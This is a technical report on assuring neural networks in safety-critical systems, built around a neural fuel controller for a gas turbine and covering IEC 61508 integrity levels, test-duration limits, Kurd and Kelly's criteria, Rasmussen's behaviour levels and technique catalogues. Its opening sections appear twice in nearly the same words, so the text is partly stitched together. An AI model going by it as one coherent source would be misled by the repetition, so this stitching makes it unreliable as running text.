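# Assuring neural networks in safety-critical systems: techniques and levels of behaviour

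## What has to be shown before a neural network may act in a safety-critical system

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets by fitting the function to examples. Engineers use neural networks for tasks that are hard to write down as a program, such as recognising a pedestrian in an image or controlling a machine whose physics nobody has fully modelled. Some of these tasks belong to safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Before such a system goes into service, its makers need assurance, which means both justified confidence that the system is acceptably safe and the work of producing that confidence. Most of the well-tried methods for assuring ordinary software depend on a person reading the program, and nobody can read a table of weights that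 way.

### A network that sets the fuel flow of a gas turbine

The rest of this report uses the example of a gas turbine that drives a generator. Many times a second, a neural network reads the shaft speed and gas temperature and sets the fuel flow between 0.2 and 1.0 kg/s. The shaft is in overspeed above 105% of its rated speed. The force that pulls a spinning disc apart grows with the square of the speed, so 5% more speed puts about 10% more load on the metal, and a disc that bursts can throw fragments through the casing. The example's numbers are illustrative. A real turbine would also have a separate overspeed trip, but the example leaves it out for now so that only the fuel command determines whether the shaft stays within its limit.

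The network itself is small. It has 20 neurons, and each one multiplies the two inputs by its own weights, adds a constant, and passes the result on if it is positive (otherwise it passes on zero). With speed *s* and temperature *t* as fractions of their rated values, neuron number *i* computes

h_i = max(0, a_i·s + b_i·t + c_i)

and the fuel flow is a weighted sum of the 20 results plus one more constant. A neuron with a = −2.0, b = 0.5 and c = 2.0 gives 0.45 at rated speed and 90% temperature, and a little less as the shaft speeds up. The whole function contains 81 such numbers. The training program starts them at random, compares the computed fuel flow with the correct flow in each recorded example, and shifts all 81 slightly in the direction that shrinks the difference, over and over.

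Once training stops and the weights are fixed, the network always gives the same fuel flow for the same inputs. The difficulty is that data determine what it does, rather than instructions as in a classical program. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, makes this distinction.

### Hazards, failures and integrity levels

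A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to an accident. In the example, overspeed is the hazard and the disc bursting is the accident.

Three more terms describe how a system gets into such a state. A fault is a defect or disturbance, an error is the wrong internal state it causes, and a failure is the wrong service that results. For example, a stray particle might strike a memory chip (the fault) and change one weight from 0.5 to 8.5 (the error), so that the network commands far too much fuel (the failure). Not every fault leads to a failure, and much of safety engineering consists of stopping this sequence early. Machine learning specialists use "error" to mean the difference between what a network computes and what it should compute, which causes some confusion between the two professions.

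How rare a failure must be depends on the harm it could cause. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Engineers analyse the hazards and assign a level to each safety function. For a function that works continuously, like the fuel control, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 fewer than one in 100 million. IEC (1998) also set a lower limit on this rate, about one dangerous failure in a billion hours for a single system.

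The makers then present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (Kurd and Kelly, 2003) takes its definition from a British defence standard, which requires a "reasoned justification based on objective evidence". A good test score is one piece of that evidence, but the makers still have to make the argument.

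### Three sources of danger

Random hardware faults occur when components wear out, break or suffer disturbances. Examples are the flipped memory bit above and a temperature sensor that burns out. Nobody can predict when the next fault will occur, but engineers can estimate how often faults occur and add spare parts accordingly.

Design faults are mistakes that people make while specifying, programming or building the system. If a programmer passes the gas temperature to the network in Fahrenheit but the training data was in Celsius, every turbine running that software has the defect from its first day, and so does a spare computer running the same software.

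The remaining source is functional insufficiency, in which nothing is broken but the network has not learned the right function for some situations. Suppose the generator suddenly disconnects from the grid. The shaft loses its load and speeds up. The training records contain very few such events, so with the speed at 102% and rising, the network still commands a flow of 0.7 kg/s, well inside its allowed range, and the shaft goes past 105%. The sensors were right, the computer calculated correctly, and the programmers followed their instructions.

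Delseny and colleagues distinguish several causes of the network's error. Twenty neurons may be too few to follow a sharp bend in the ideal fuel curve, so that even the best choice of weights leaves a gap (approximation error). The examples are only a sample of the conditions the turbine will meet, so the function that fits them best may differ from the one that fits reality best (estimation error). Training may also produce weights that are not the best even for those examples (optimisation error). More records of load loss would help with the estimation error but would not reduce the approximation error of a network that is too small.

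Functional insufficiencies are kept apart from design faults for a practical reason. A design fault departs from a specification or a rule of good programming, so a reviewer who knows the rule can find it. The bad fuel command after load loss may not violate any such rule. One could still call a functional insufficiency a design fault, because IEC 61508 defines a systematic failure as one with a definite cause that only a change to the design or a similar factor can remove, and retraining a network is surely such a change.

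### Why code review does not reach the weights

A conventional controller might be required to cut fuel to the minimum above 103% of rated speed. A line in its program would then compare the speed with 1.03 and set the flow to 0.2 kg/s. A reviewer can find that line, check it and note which requirement it fulfils, a practice known as requirements tracing. The neural network's 81 numbers contain no such line. If the engineers expressed the requirement at all, they did so by including training examples that pair high shaft speeds with low fuel flows.

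The choice of training data takes the place of a written specification, so there are no individual statements to trace. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions, covers this point, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the report unchanged. Engineers can at least accept this problem on paper, but I think a second one troubles them more once they start making changes.

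## What has to be shown before a neural network may act in a safety-critical system

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets by fitting the function to examples. Engineers use neural networks for tasks that are hard to write down as a program, such as recognising a pedestrian in an image or controlling a machine whose physics nobody has fully modelled. Some of these tasks belong to safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Before such a system goes into service, its makers need justified confidence that it is acceptably safe. Both this confidence and the work of producing it are called assurance. Most of the well-tried ways of assuring ordinary software depend on a person understanding the program by reading it, which nobody can do with a table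 of weights.

### A network that sets the fuel flow of a gas turbine

The rest of this report uses one example, a gas turbine that drives a generator. A neural network reads the shaft speed and gas temperature many times a second and sets the fuel flow between 0.2 and 1.0 kg/s. The shaft is in overspeed above 105% of its rated speed. The force that pulls a spinning disc apart grows with the square of the speed, so 5% more speed puts about 10% more load on the metal. A disc that bursts can throw fragments through the casing. The numbers in this example are illustrative. A real turbine would also have a separate overspeed trip, but the example leaves it out for now, so only the fuel command keeps the shaft within its limit.

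The network itself is small. It has 20 neurons, and each one multiplies the two inputs by its own weights, adds a constant, and passes the result on if it is positive (otherwise it passes on zero). With speed *s* and temperature *t* as fractions of their rated values, neuron number *i* computes

h_i = max(0, a_i·s + b_i·t + c_i)

and the fuel flow is a weighted sum of the 20 results plus one more constant. A neuron with a = −2.0, b = 0.5 and c = 2.0 gives 0.45 at rated speed and 90% temperature, and a little less as the shaft speeds up. The whole function contains 81 such numbers. The training program starts them at random, compares the computed fuel flow with the correct flow in each recorded example, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that shrinks the difference, over and over.

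Once training stops and the weights stay fixed, the same inputs always give the same fuel flow, so repeatability is not the difficulty. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the aviation, rail and car industries, points out that a learned program's behaviour is determined by data, not by instructions as in a classical program.

### Hazards, failures and integrity levels

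A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to an accident. In the example, overspeed is the hazard and the disc bursting is the accident.

A fault is a defect or disturbance, an error is the wrong internal state it causes, and a failure is the wrong external behaviour that results. For example, a stray particle strikes a memory chip (the fault) and changes one weight from 0.5 to 8.5 (the error), and the network then outputs a fuel command that is far too high (the failure). Not every fault leads to a failure, and much of safety engineering consists of preventing faults from doing so. Machine learning specialists use "error" to mean the distance between the function a network has learned and the one it should have learned.

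The more harm a failure can do, the rarer it must be. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Engineers analyse the hazards and assign a level to each safety function. For a function that works continuously, like the fuel control, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 requires fewer than one in 100 million. IEC (1998) also set a lower limit on the failure rate, about one in a billion hours for a single system.

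The makers then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (Kurd and Kelly, 2003) takes its definition from a British defence standard, which requires a "reasoned justification based on objective evidence". A good test score can be part of that evidence, but the makers must also explain how the evidence shows that the system is acceptably safe.

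### Three sources of danger

Random hardware faults happen when components wear out, break or suffer disturbances. Examples are the corrupted weight above and a temperature sensor that burns out. Nobody can predict when the next fault will happen, but engineers can estimate how often faults occur and add spare parts accordingly.

Design faults are mistakes that people make while specifying, programming or building the system. If a programmer passes the gas temperature to the network in Fahrenheit but the network was trained on Celsius, every turbine running that software has the defect from its first day, and so does any spare computer running it.

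A system with a functional insufficiency can fail even though nothing in it is broken. Suppose the generator suddenly disconnects from the grid. The load on the shaft vanishes and its speed climbs. The training records contain very few such events, so the network has not learned the right function for them. At 102% speed and rising, it still commands a flow of 0.7 kg/s, which is well inside the allowed range, and the shaft goes past 105%. The sensors read correctly, the computer did the arithmetic correctly, and the program had no bug.

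Delseny and colleagues distinguish three ways learning can fall short. Twenty neurons may be too few to follow a sharp bend in the ideal fuel curve, so even the best weights leave a gap (approximation error). The examples are only a sample of the conditions the turbine will encounter, so the function that best fits the examples may not best fit real operation (estimation error). Training may also end with weights that are not the best even for the examples (optimisation error). More records of load loss would reduce the estimation error but not the approximation error of a network that is too small.

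The reason for separating functional insufficiencies from design faults is practical. A reviewer can find a design fault by looking for departures from a specification or a rule of good programming, but there may be no such departure behind the bad fuel command after load loss. A functional insufficiency still arguably fits the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure, which has a definite cause that only a change to the design, or to something similar, can remove, because retraining a network is such a change.

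### Why code review does not reach the weights

A conventional controller might have the requirement "above 103% of rated speed, cut fuel to the minimum". A line in its program would compare the speed with 1.03 and set the flow to 0.2 kg/s. A reviewer can find that line, check it and note which requirement it fulfils, a practice known as requirements tracing. The network's 81 numbers contain no such line. If the engineers expressed the requirement at all, they did so by including records that pair high shaft speeds with low fuel flows in the training examples.

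The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces unchanged ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions. According to the report, the choice of training data replaces the written specification, so there are no individual statements to trace. Engineers also can't check their safety measures one at a time. In a conventional program, they try to keep such measures from interfering with each other. In a neural network, if they add 500 records of load loss to the turbine's training data, retraining may change all 81 numbers, and with them the fuel flow at start-up, which had been fine.

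Measures of test coverage also lose their meaning. Testers of ordinary code measure the share of lines and branches their tests run, because different branches usually handle different situations. In the turbine network, a single test runs every line of the program and so scores 100%, even though it tries only one combination of speed and temperature.

Some of the old methods still apply. The program that does the network's multiplication and addition is ordinary software, and engineers can review it as such. The Bureau of Indian Standards text likewise says that coding standards apply to the software libraries but are very difficult to apply to the model.

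### How long a test would have to run

Even if nobody can interpret a neural network's weights, an engineer can test it as a black box by running it for a long time and counting failures. The engineer must determine how long the test needs to run.

Suppose dangerous failures come at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that a test of T hours passes without one is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most λ, the tester needs a test so long that a system with a rate of λ would get through it cleanly only 5% of the time:

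e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of one in a billion hours, T is about 3 billion hours. The table shows the same calculation for the upper limit of each integrity level.

| Rate to be shown (per hour) | Level | Failure-free hours | Years on one turbine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 |
| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 3 million | 340 |
| 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | 300 million | 34,000 |
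| 10⁻⁹ | floor for a single system | 3 billion | 340,000 |

Testing is a realistic option at SIL 1, where 34 turbines could complete it in a year. At the bottom of the table, a thousand turbines would need more than three centuries to run the required 3 billion hours. A single failure during the test would raise that requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers respond to the failure by retraining, the count starts again, because the earlier hours tested a different network.

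Simulation could make 3 billion hours of testing feasible, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulator. A thousand computers, each simulating the turbine at a thousand times real speed, would finish in about four months. The simulator would have to reproduce load losses, sticking valves and failing sensors as often, and in the same combinations, as they occur in service, and nobody has a billion hours of turbine records to check whether it does.

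In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and independently Littlewood and Strigini, argued against relying on tests alone for software in general. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) apply this argument to neural networks in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*. They accept that some methods ease the problem, such as bootstrapping, in which a period of safe operation helps to justify the next one. But they conclude that high assurance in the network itself requires knowing or controlling something of its inner workings.

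### Advisory roles and the wording of IEC 61508

For a long time, neural networks in safety-critical systems usually only gave advice, and a person or a conventional system made the decisions. In 2003, Kurd and Kelly found this arrangement typical in medicine, industry and defence, and attributed it to the lack of any convincing safety argument. There were exceptions. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes NASA flights of the early 2000s in which a neural network adjusted the control commands of a modified F-15 fighter so that the pilot could fly normally despite the loss of some control surfaces. These were experimental flights over mostly empty desert, with a pilot on board.

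IEC 61508 formalised this caution. Its part on software grades techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL), from "highly recommended" down to "not recommended", and the 2010 edition includes "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" among them. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, this technique is rated neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at every higher level.

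It is unclear whether that amounts to a ban. Lundteigen, in the university textbook chapter *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI, but also explains "not recommended" as strong advice against a measure, which a developer who uses it anyway should justify. On that reading, the row places a heavy burden of proof on the developer but does not prohibit AI. The row is also narrow, since it concerns fault correction, which is not what a fuel controller does. Still, Lundteigen's reasons for the restriction apply reasonably well to the turbine network: its specification is implicit in the data, its code cannot be reviewed in the usual way, its workings are hard to understand, and incomplete training data can make it behave unexpectedly.

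The restriction still applies in December 2026, though perhaps not for much longer. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. In the new general part, IEC (2026) uses "software technology classes" to clarify how the standard applies to AI. A draft that BSI, the British standards body, released for comment covers class I (roughly, AI that can meet the existing requirements) on its own. It covers class II, which needs extra measures, only together with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For the software part, IEC (2026) lists separate guidance on data-driven systems among the main changes, but the list does not mention the row on AI. A project that starts now should plan for the 2010 wording.

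How strict the restriction is depends on what the network is responsible for. Winther and Fredriksen argue that developers often make a network safety-critical unnecessarily. If developers restore the turbine's independent overspeed trip, a bad fuel command causes an unwanted shutdown instead of a burst disc. That is a reliability problem, which usually requires much less rigorous evidence. But the developers must also show that the network cannot disable the trip or give it false inputs.

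### Kurd and Kelly's four criteria

Integrity levels fix how seldom a function may fail. They do not tell a developer what to establish about a network in particular. Kurd and Kelly proposed four criteria for that purpose, meant to apply to most types of network:

1. Correct function. The network represents the function that its designers wanted, or a part of that function for which they have identified and dealt with all the hazards. For the turbine this means the right fuel flow at every combination of speed and temperature that it will meet.
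2. Repeatable behaviour. What the network does stays predictable, and further learning does not spoil answers that used to be right. A turbine network that adapts to summer heat must not forget how to start in winter.
3. Tolerance of faulty inputs. If a temperature sensor breaks and reports −40 °C, the network or something in front of it either detects and suppresses the reading, or makes sure that the resulting state is safe. Kurd and Kelly treat this one as optional, depending on the application.
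4. No hazardous output. Whatever the inputs, the fuel command does not create a hazard.

Correct function is by far the hardest requirement to establish. Kurd and Kelly ask for an analysis of the individual neurons and weights, and do not accept black-box evidence such as varying the inputs and watching the output. They point to modular networks, whose parts have a recognisable meaning. In networks built from explicit rules, that meaning is clearer still. The ban on hazardous outputs is less demanding, because a developer can meet it with limits or a monitor outside the network, without knowing why the network computed what it did. One example is a safety bag, which stops a system from entering an unsafe state whatever the main component does.

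The fourth criterion is therefore attractive, but it must be worded carefully. Kurd and Kelly call an output hazardous if it lies outside a specified set or departs from the target function. If the set is 0.2 to 1.0 kg/s, it includes the 0.7 kg/s output after the loss of load, even though the shaft goes into overspeed. The set has to depend on the state of the turbine, because an output that is safe at 95% speed under full load is not safe at 102% speed with no load.

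Meeting the criteria also reduces performance, as Kurd and Kelly acknowledge. The easiest way to secure repeatable behaviour is to train the network during development and freeze its weights before it goes into service. The evidence then stays valid because the network in service is the one engineers analysed. But a frozen network cannot adjust as the turbine's blades wear, and the ability to adapt may have been the reason for choosing a neural network.

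## Classifying a network by its level of behaviour and choosing techniques

Kurd and Kelly's criteria set out what a developer must establish about a network, but not which techniques to use. The choice depends partly on the kind of task. A network may convert shaft speed directly into fuel flow, recognise an alarm and select the matching procedure, or work out a response to an unforeseen breakdown. Putting numerical limits on the output, for example, is useful when the network sets a fuel flow but does little when it chooses between procedures.

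Engineers call the three levels of behaviour skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based. No published scheme seems to map these levels directly to assurance techniques. The closest is *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024), which uses the levels, originally a description of human operators, to sort the ways automation fails. Matching techniques to levels therefore takes some inference, and knowing the levels' original purpose helps.

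### Rasmussen's three levels

The levels come from *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) by Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. He wanted to help control-room designers predict how operators would behave in both routine work and rare emergencies.

Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious attention, as when a cyclist keeps her balance but cannot say how. Rasmussen calls the information at this level a signal, meaning a continuous quantity such as the distance of a needle from its set point. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and follows a stored rule, which may come from experience, a colleague or a written procedure. The information is now a sign, which triggers the rule but does not help the person predict how the plant will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person sets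 a goal, considers several plans and predicts their effects from a mental model of the plant. The information is then a symbol, which the person can use in reasoning.

An operator can use the same flowmeter at all three levels. When holding the needle at its set point and correcting each small deviation, the operator uses it as a signal. If the valve is closed and the needle is not where it should be, the operator follows a rule and recalibrates the meter. If the reading is still wrong, the rule no longer helps, so the operator has to think about the pipe and the valve, and may conclude that there is a leak.

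People find it hard to stop looking for a rule and start reasoning. Rasmussen illustrates this with testimony from an operator at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. After the accident there, the operator told Congress that the crew had been trying to work out which procedure to follow, but nobody had written one for what was happening.

He also warns that the boundary between skills and rules "is not quite distinct", because it shifts with training and attention. In general, people can report the rules they use but cannot describe the basis of a skill. Smithsrisca's *Rasmussen (1983)*, a summary of the paper, concludes that if you cannot explain how you do something, it must be skill-based. This test does not work for neural networks. The turbine network outputs only a fuel flow, and a language model's explanation of its own answer may not describe how it computed that answer. Engineers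 therefore have to write down the supposed rule themselves and check whether the network follows it.

### The same levels in machines

In van Paassen and colleagues' version, a controller that acts continuously on its measurements, such as an autopilot holding a heading, works at the skill level. Sensors and their filters belong there too. Automation works at the rule level when a set of conditions triggers a fixed action.

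Their main example is MCAS, the software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. The original version activated when the measured angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) exceeded a threshold, the autopilot was off, and the flaps were fully retracted. It then commanded 8.5 seconds of nose-down trim, and repeated this for as long as the conditions held. In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, the angle-of-attack reading was false. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that a person watching that reading would have seen an aircraft apparently stalling from the start of the flight while it accelerated and climbed normally, and would have blamed the sensor. The revised software also requires that the two sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees and that MCAS has not already acted in the same event.

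A reviewer who compared the original program with its three conditions would probably have found nothing wrong, even though the rule itself did not suit the situation. An engineer therefore has to classify both the network's behaviour and the behaviour that each situation requires. Problems arise when a situation requires a higher level of behaviour than the network can provide.

How often that happens depends largely on the surroundings. Van Paassen and colleagues contrast closed systems, such as an elevator in a shaft that nothing else enters, with open ones, such as a car in street traffic. An engine is closer to the elevator. They mention the digital controllers that keep aircraft engines within their operating limits, which are so reliable that pilots could not improve safety by taking over. Their record shows that engine control is a reasonable task for a machine working below the knowledge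 level, but it proves nothing about neural networks, because these controllers run conventional software.

The levels also separate two kinds of failure. Van Paassen and colleagues compare a worn sensor or broken actuator to a human slip at the skill level, where someone attempts the right action but does not complete it. They compare automation that works as programmed in a context its designers misjudged to a human mistake at the rule level. On one 737 MAX, a device opened the cockpit door when cabin pressure failed, as its designers intended, but the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. Fault detection could have caught a broken latch, but catching this mistake required someone to check the rule against the cabin layout.

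### Which tasks Cummings would give to machines

*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) provides a framework that engineers can use to decide whether to automate a task. It orders Rasmussen's three levels by increasing uncertainty and adds a fourth, expertise, for people who have applied their knowledge under very different conditions. For example, a pilot who has dealt with many system failures has more expertise than one who has flown the same number of hours without incident.

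Cummings considers skill-based tasks the best candidates for automation, provided that sensors reliably report the system's state and its deviation from the target. Computers hold an aircraft steady better than pilots do, because people struggle to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes and their muscles respond about half a second late. Driverless mining trucks repeat their routes so exactly that engineers had to program in some variation to stop them wearing ruts in the road. Rule-based tasks are possible candidates if the rules are well established and tested. For knowledge-based tasks, Cummings limits machines to organising and filtering data and leaves decisions that need expertise to people working with the machine.

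*Informing Autonomous System Design* (Cummings, 2018) presents the framework as a way for people from different technical backgrounds to think about allocating tasks between people and machines. Its purpose is allocation rather than assurance, but its conditions amount to a list of things that a safety case must support. If the turbine network is acceptable only because its sensors are reliable, its makers need evidence about the speed and temperature sensors as well as the network's weights. Cummings points to the crash of Air France 447 in 2009, when ice in the airspeed probes gave the crew false information and they could not cope with the uncertainty.

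Cummings's condition for rule-based tasks is harder to meet than it looks. A computer follows a procedure more consistently than a person, but it may start the wrong one, and the choice depends on sensor data. Rule-based algorithms cover only the variables their designers thought of, which is why she calls them brittle. She describes the levels as a continuum, so a task can move up the scale when the weather changes or a sensor degrades, even if the network stays the same.

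### Reasoning, and evidence that the reasoning is safe

Seven years later, Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, argued that machine learning lacks top-down reasoning. Bottom-up reasoning builds a picture of the world from sensory input, and top-down reasoning fills the gaps using expectation and experience. A driver who sees a lane marking half covered by snow infers where the rest of it runs, but the vision systems of the time often could not. In Las Vegas in 2017, a tractor-trailer that was backing up slowly collided with a driverless shuttle. The truck's driver had expected the vehicle behind to make room, but the shuttle had no rule for the situation and could not reverse. Cummings doubted that combining neural networks with explicitly programmed rules would help, since neither could handle much uncertainty. She concluded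 that AI should not operate in safety-critical systems without significant human oversight.

The strongest AI models of late 2026 solve research problems in mathematics and finish long engineering tasks for which nobody gave them a procedure. This is knowledge-based behaviour by any ordinary reading of Rasmussen. Van Paassen and colleagues judged in 2024 that current automation needed only the skill and rule levels. That judgement is now out of date for systems that contain such a model, though it still fits a fuel controller with 20 neurons.

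However, a model's ability to reason is not evidence that its reasoning is safe. Suppose a large model responds correctly to a hundred unfamiliar turbine faults in a simulator. The next fault may resemble none of them, and there is no rule or numerical range for checking the response in advance. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the British nuclear regulator, adds that the missing specification and opaque workings, which already hamper code review, also make hazard analysis very difficult. Cummings's call for human oversight therefore still applies, but now more because evidence of safety is lacking than because the model is unable to reason.

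Rasmussen similarly wrote that successful performance does not validate a model of human behaviour, and that only tests of the model's limits and errors can. Cummings likewise objects to companies that treat a demonstration as a test. Driving well on sunny, clearly marked roads demonstrates a system in a relevant environment, but a realistic environment includes snow, low sun and faded paint.

Proposals for using foundation models (large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks) in physical plants mostly keep them away from the fast controls. Adelard mentions language models that would summarise plant data in answer to operators' questions, or draft safety cases. At the turbine, such a model might read the alarms and suggest why a bearing has begun to vibrate, and an engineer would have time to question the suggestion. After a loss of load, however, the shaft can reach overspeed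 within seconds, too quickly for a person approving each fuel command to prevent it. Advice also carries risks. Adelard warns that operators may have to supervise the AI and diagnose its faults as they emerge, which is difficult for someone who needs the model's help.

### Access, point of control and use

Besides the level of behaviour, other factors restrict the choice of techniques, including whether engineers have access to the inside of the network. Winther and Fredriksen divide approaches into black-box ones, which assume nothing about the inside of the network, and white-box or grey-box ones, which use or change at least part of it. They consider black-box approaches limited in practice to checking outputs and using safety bags. With access to the inside, engineers can also attempt formal proof or control how the network develops during training, although Winther and Fredriksen consider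 proof impractical for networks with very many parameters. Rule extraction has variants in both groups.

Access to a network's internals does not depend on its level of behaviour. The makers of the turbine network can use every technique on it because they have all 81 of its numbers. If a supplier delivered the same network in a sealed controller, it would still be skill-based, but a buyer could only test it and check its outputs.

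Controls can also be divided by whether they act inside the model or on its visible behaviour. Capping the output of neuron 7 at 0.6 is an internal control, and capping the fuel flow at 1.0 kg/s is a visible one. Retraining may completely change neuron 7's role in the calculation, so engineers would have to justify its cap again. The fuel-flow cap keeps its meaning because it comes from a requirement on the turbine. However, an internal control can act earlier, sometimes before an error reaches the output. For a knowledge-based system, visible controls are usually easier to defend, because engineers can connect a limit on the fuel valve's opening to a hazard far more easily than they can connect a pattern of internal values to one.

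ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, classifies AI technology and its use separately. Technology classes I and II also appear in the draft of IEC 61508. Class III is for AI that existing standards do not cover and for which nobody knows a sufficient set of extra measures. The usage levels depend on the AI's role, as in the turbine examples.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the turbine |
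|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make automatic decisions | The network sets the fuel flow and there is no separate trip |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A network reports a drifting sensor to the maintenance crew |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A network computes the fuel table for a conventional controller |
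| B2 | Used only in development, for a function without automatic decisions | A language model helps to write software for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The network sets the fuel flow and an independent trip guards the shaft |
| D | Outside the safety function and sufficiently separated from it | A network forecasts next month's fuel bill |

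Restoring the trip moves the fuel network from A1 to C, with no change to its weights. It does not reach D, because bad commands would make the trip act more often. The B levels are easy to forget. Adelard expects commercial products to contain more and more code written by language models, so a project may depend on AI even if its engineers never chose to use any.

The usage levels help more than the classes in choosing techniques. A developer can assign a level such as A1 or C from a drawing of the system, but to decide between class II and class III, they must already know whether adequate methods exist, which is most of what they were selecting techniques to learn. The turbine network probably belongs in class II, since it is small enough for thorough analysis but lacks a readable specification. A large language model in direct control of the fuel valve would be hard to place anywhere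 but class III.

### The Fraunhofer catalogue of 2019 and later surveys

*Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* (Adler, Akram and colleagues, 2019), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, also sorts techniques by the problem each one addresses. Hardening here means improving the network itself until it can be relied on for safety, rather than putting a conventional supervisor beside it.

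A search of the Scopus database in September 2018 found 885 documents. Screening by title and abstract reduced these to 185. The researchers dropped 28 papers whose full text they could not obtain, and reading the rest left 43. From these they collected ten challenges and 54 methods. The table gives the number of methods for each challenge, including links between methods and challenges that the researchers added from their own reading. Many methods count under several challenges.

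| Challenge | Methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | 23 | Rule extraction, estimates of failure probability from random samples |
| Assuring safety-related properties | 9 | Formal analysis, assurance cases |
| Safety at runtime | 9 | Safety bags, monitors for unstable behaviour |
| Suitable distribution of training data | 8 | Simulation, resampling according to risk |
| Generalisation to new data | 8 | Cross-validation, adversarial training |
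| Noisy data | 7 | Training on extreme situations |
| Development process | 6 | Rule insertion, transfer learning |
| Interpretability | 5 | Highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the result |
| Convergence of training | 2 | Searching for global optima |
| Deliberate attacks on inputs | 2 | Bounds on the disturbance a network tolerates |

Adler and colleagues list at least two methods for every challenge but leave open whether any of them works well enough. They call the development of neural networks immature and compare it with software engineering several decades earlier. Their reference lists support this view, since 35 of the 54 methods have only one cited work. Rule extraction, safety bags and resilient design have the most, with five each. They also acknowledge that only one person extracted the data from each paper, so some methods may be listed under the wrong challenge.

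The catalogue now has mainly historical value, and its selection of papers needs to be interpreted with care. Adler and colleagues left out applications where a separate safety channel protected the system, because they reasoned that a network failure would then not be critical. Safety bags still appear through papers on methods, but a reader could easily underrate them. The catalogue also does not sort methods by what the network does. For example, it lists both stability monitors, which suit continuous control, and rule insertion under runtime safety.

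Later surveys widened the scope. *Artificial intelligence in safety-critical systems* reviews 92 articles under three themes: interpretable methods, explanations of a model's behaviour, and safe reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). It lists deep neural networks and Bayesian networks, which represent probabilities explicitly, as the most widely used techniques. Perez Cerrolaza and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems*, cover industry and transport, from traditional safety functions to autonomous systems. Winther and Fredriksen count close to 300 sources in that survey and say it categorises ways of using AI separately from ways of managing its safety. They also find that much of the research still aims to make the AI itself safe.

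Schwalbe (2023), in slides from the car supplier Continental, sorts methods by which safety concern they address, what they change, and when in the life cycle engineers apply them. For example, extra records of load loss address poor coverage of rare events, change the training data and are added before training. A check on the fuel command may address the same event, but it changes nothing in the network and works during operation. This sorting complements the level of behaviour because it exposes gaps in timing. If engineers apply every method before the turbine starts, the plan has no protection against a sensor that breaks afterwards.

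### Classifying the turbine network

The turbine network takes in two continuous measurements and outputs a continuous command, which suggests skill-based behaviour. An engineer can check this in two ways.

A sweep is the more informative check. The engineer holds the temperature at 90%, raises the speed in small steps and records the fuel flow. Suppose the network gives 0.74 kg/s at 101% speed, 0.70 at 102%, 0.66 at 103% and 0.62 at 104%. The flow falls steadily, with no sharp drop at 103%, so the network has not learned the rule "above 103% of rated speed, cut fuel to the minimum". The network's formula is continuous, so it could not follow that rule exactly, but it could have come close with a very steep slope near 103%.

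The engineer also replays an hour of recorded measurements twice and finds that the commands match. If they differed, something besides the current speed and temperature would be affecting the output, such as a memory of earlier readings or an instruction from an operator. The engineer would then have to look for behaviour above the skill level.

Rasmussen's blurred boundary also appears in this network, where it can be described exactly. Each of the 20 neurons outputs zero on one side of a straight line in the plane of speed and temperature, and a positive value on the other. Twenty lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions, and within each region the fuel flow is a linear function of speed and temperature. The network is therefore equivalent to at most 211 if-then rules. Nobody would recognise these rules as operating procedures, and few would correspond to a requirement.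 It makes sense to call a network rule-based only if it follows rules that engineers can state in terms of the task and compare with the turbine's requirements.

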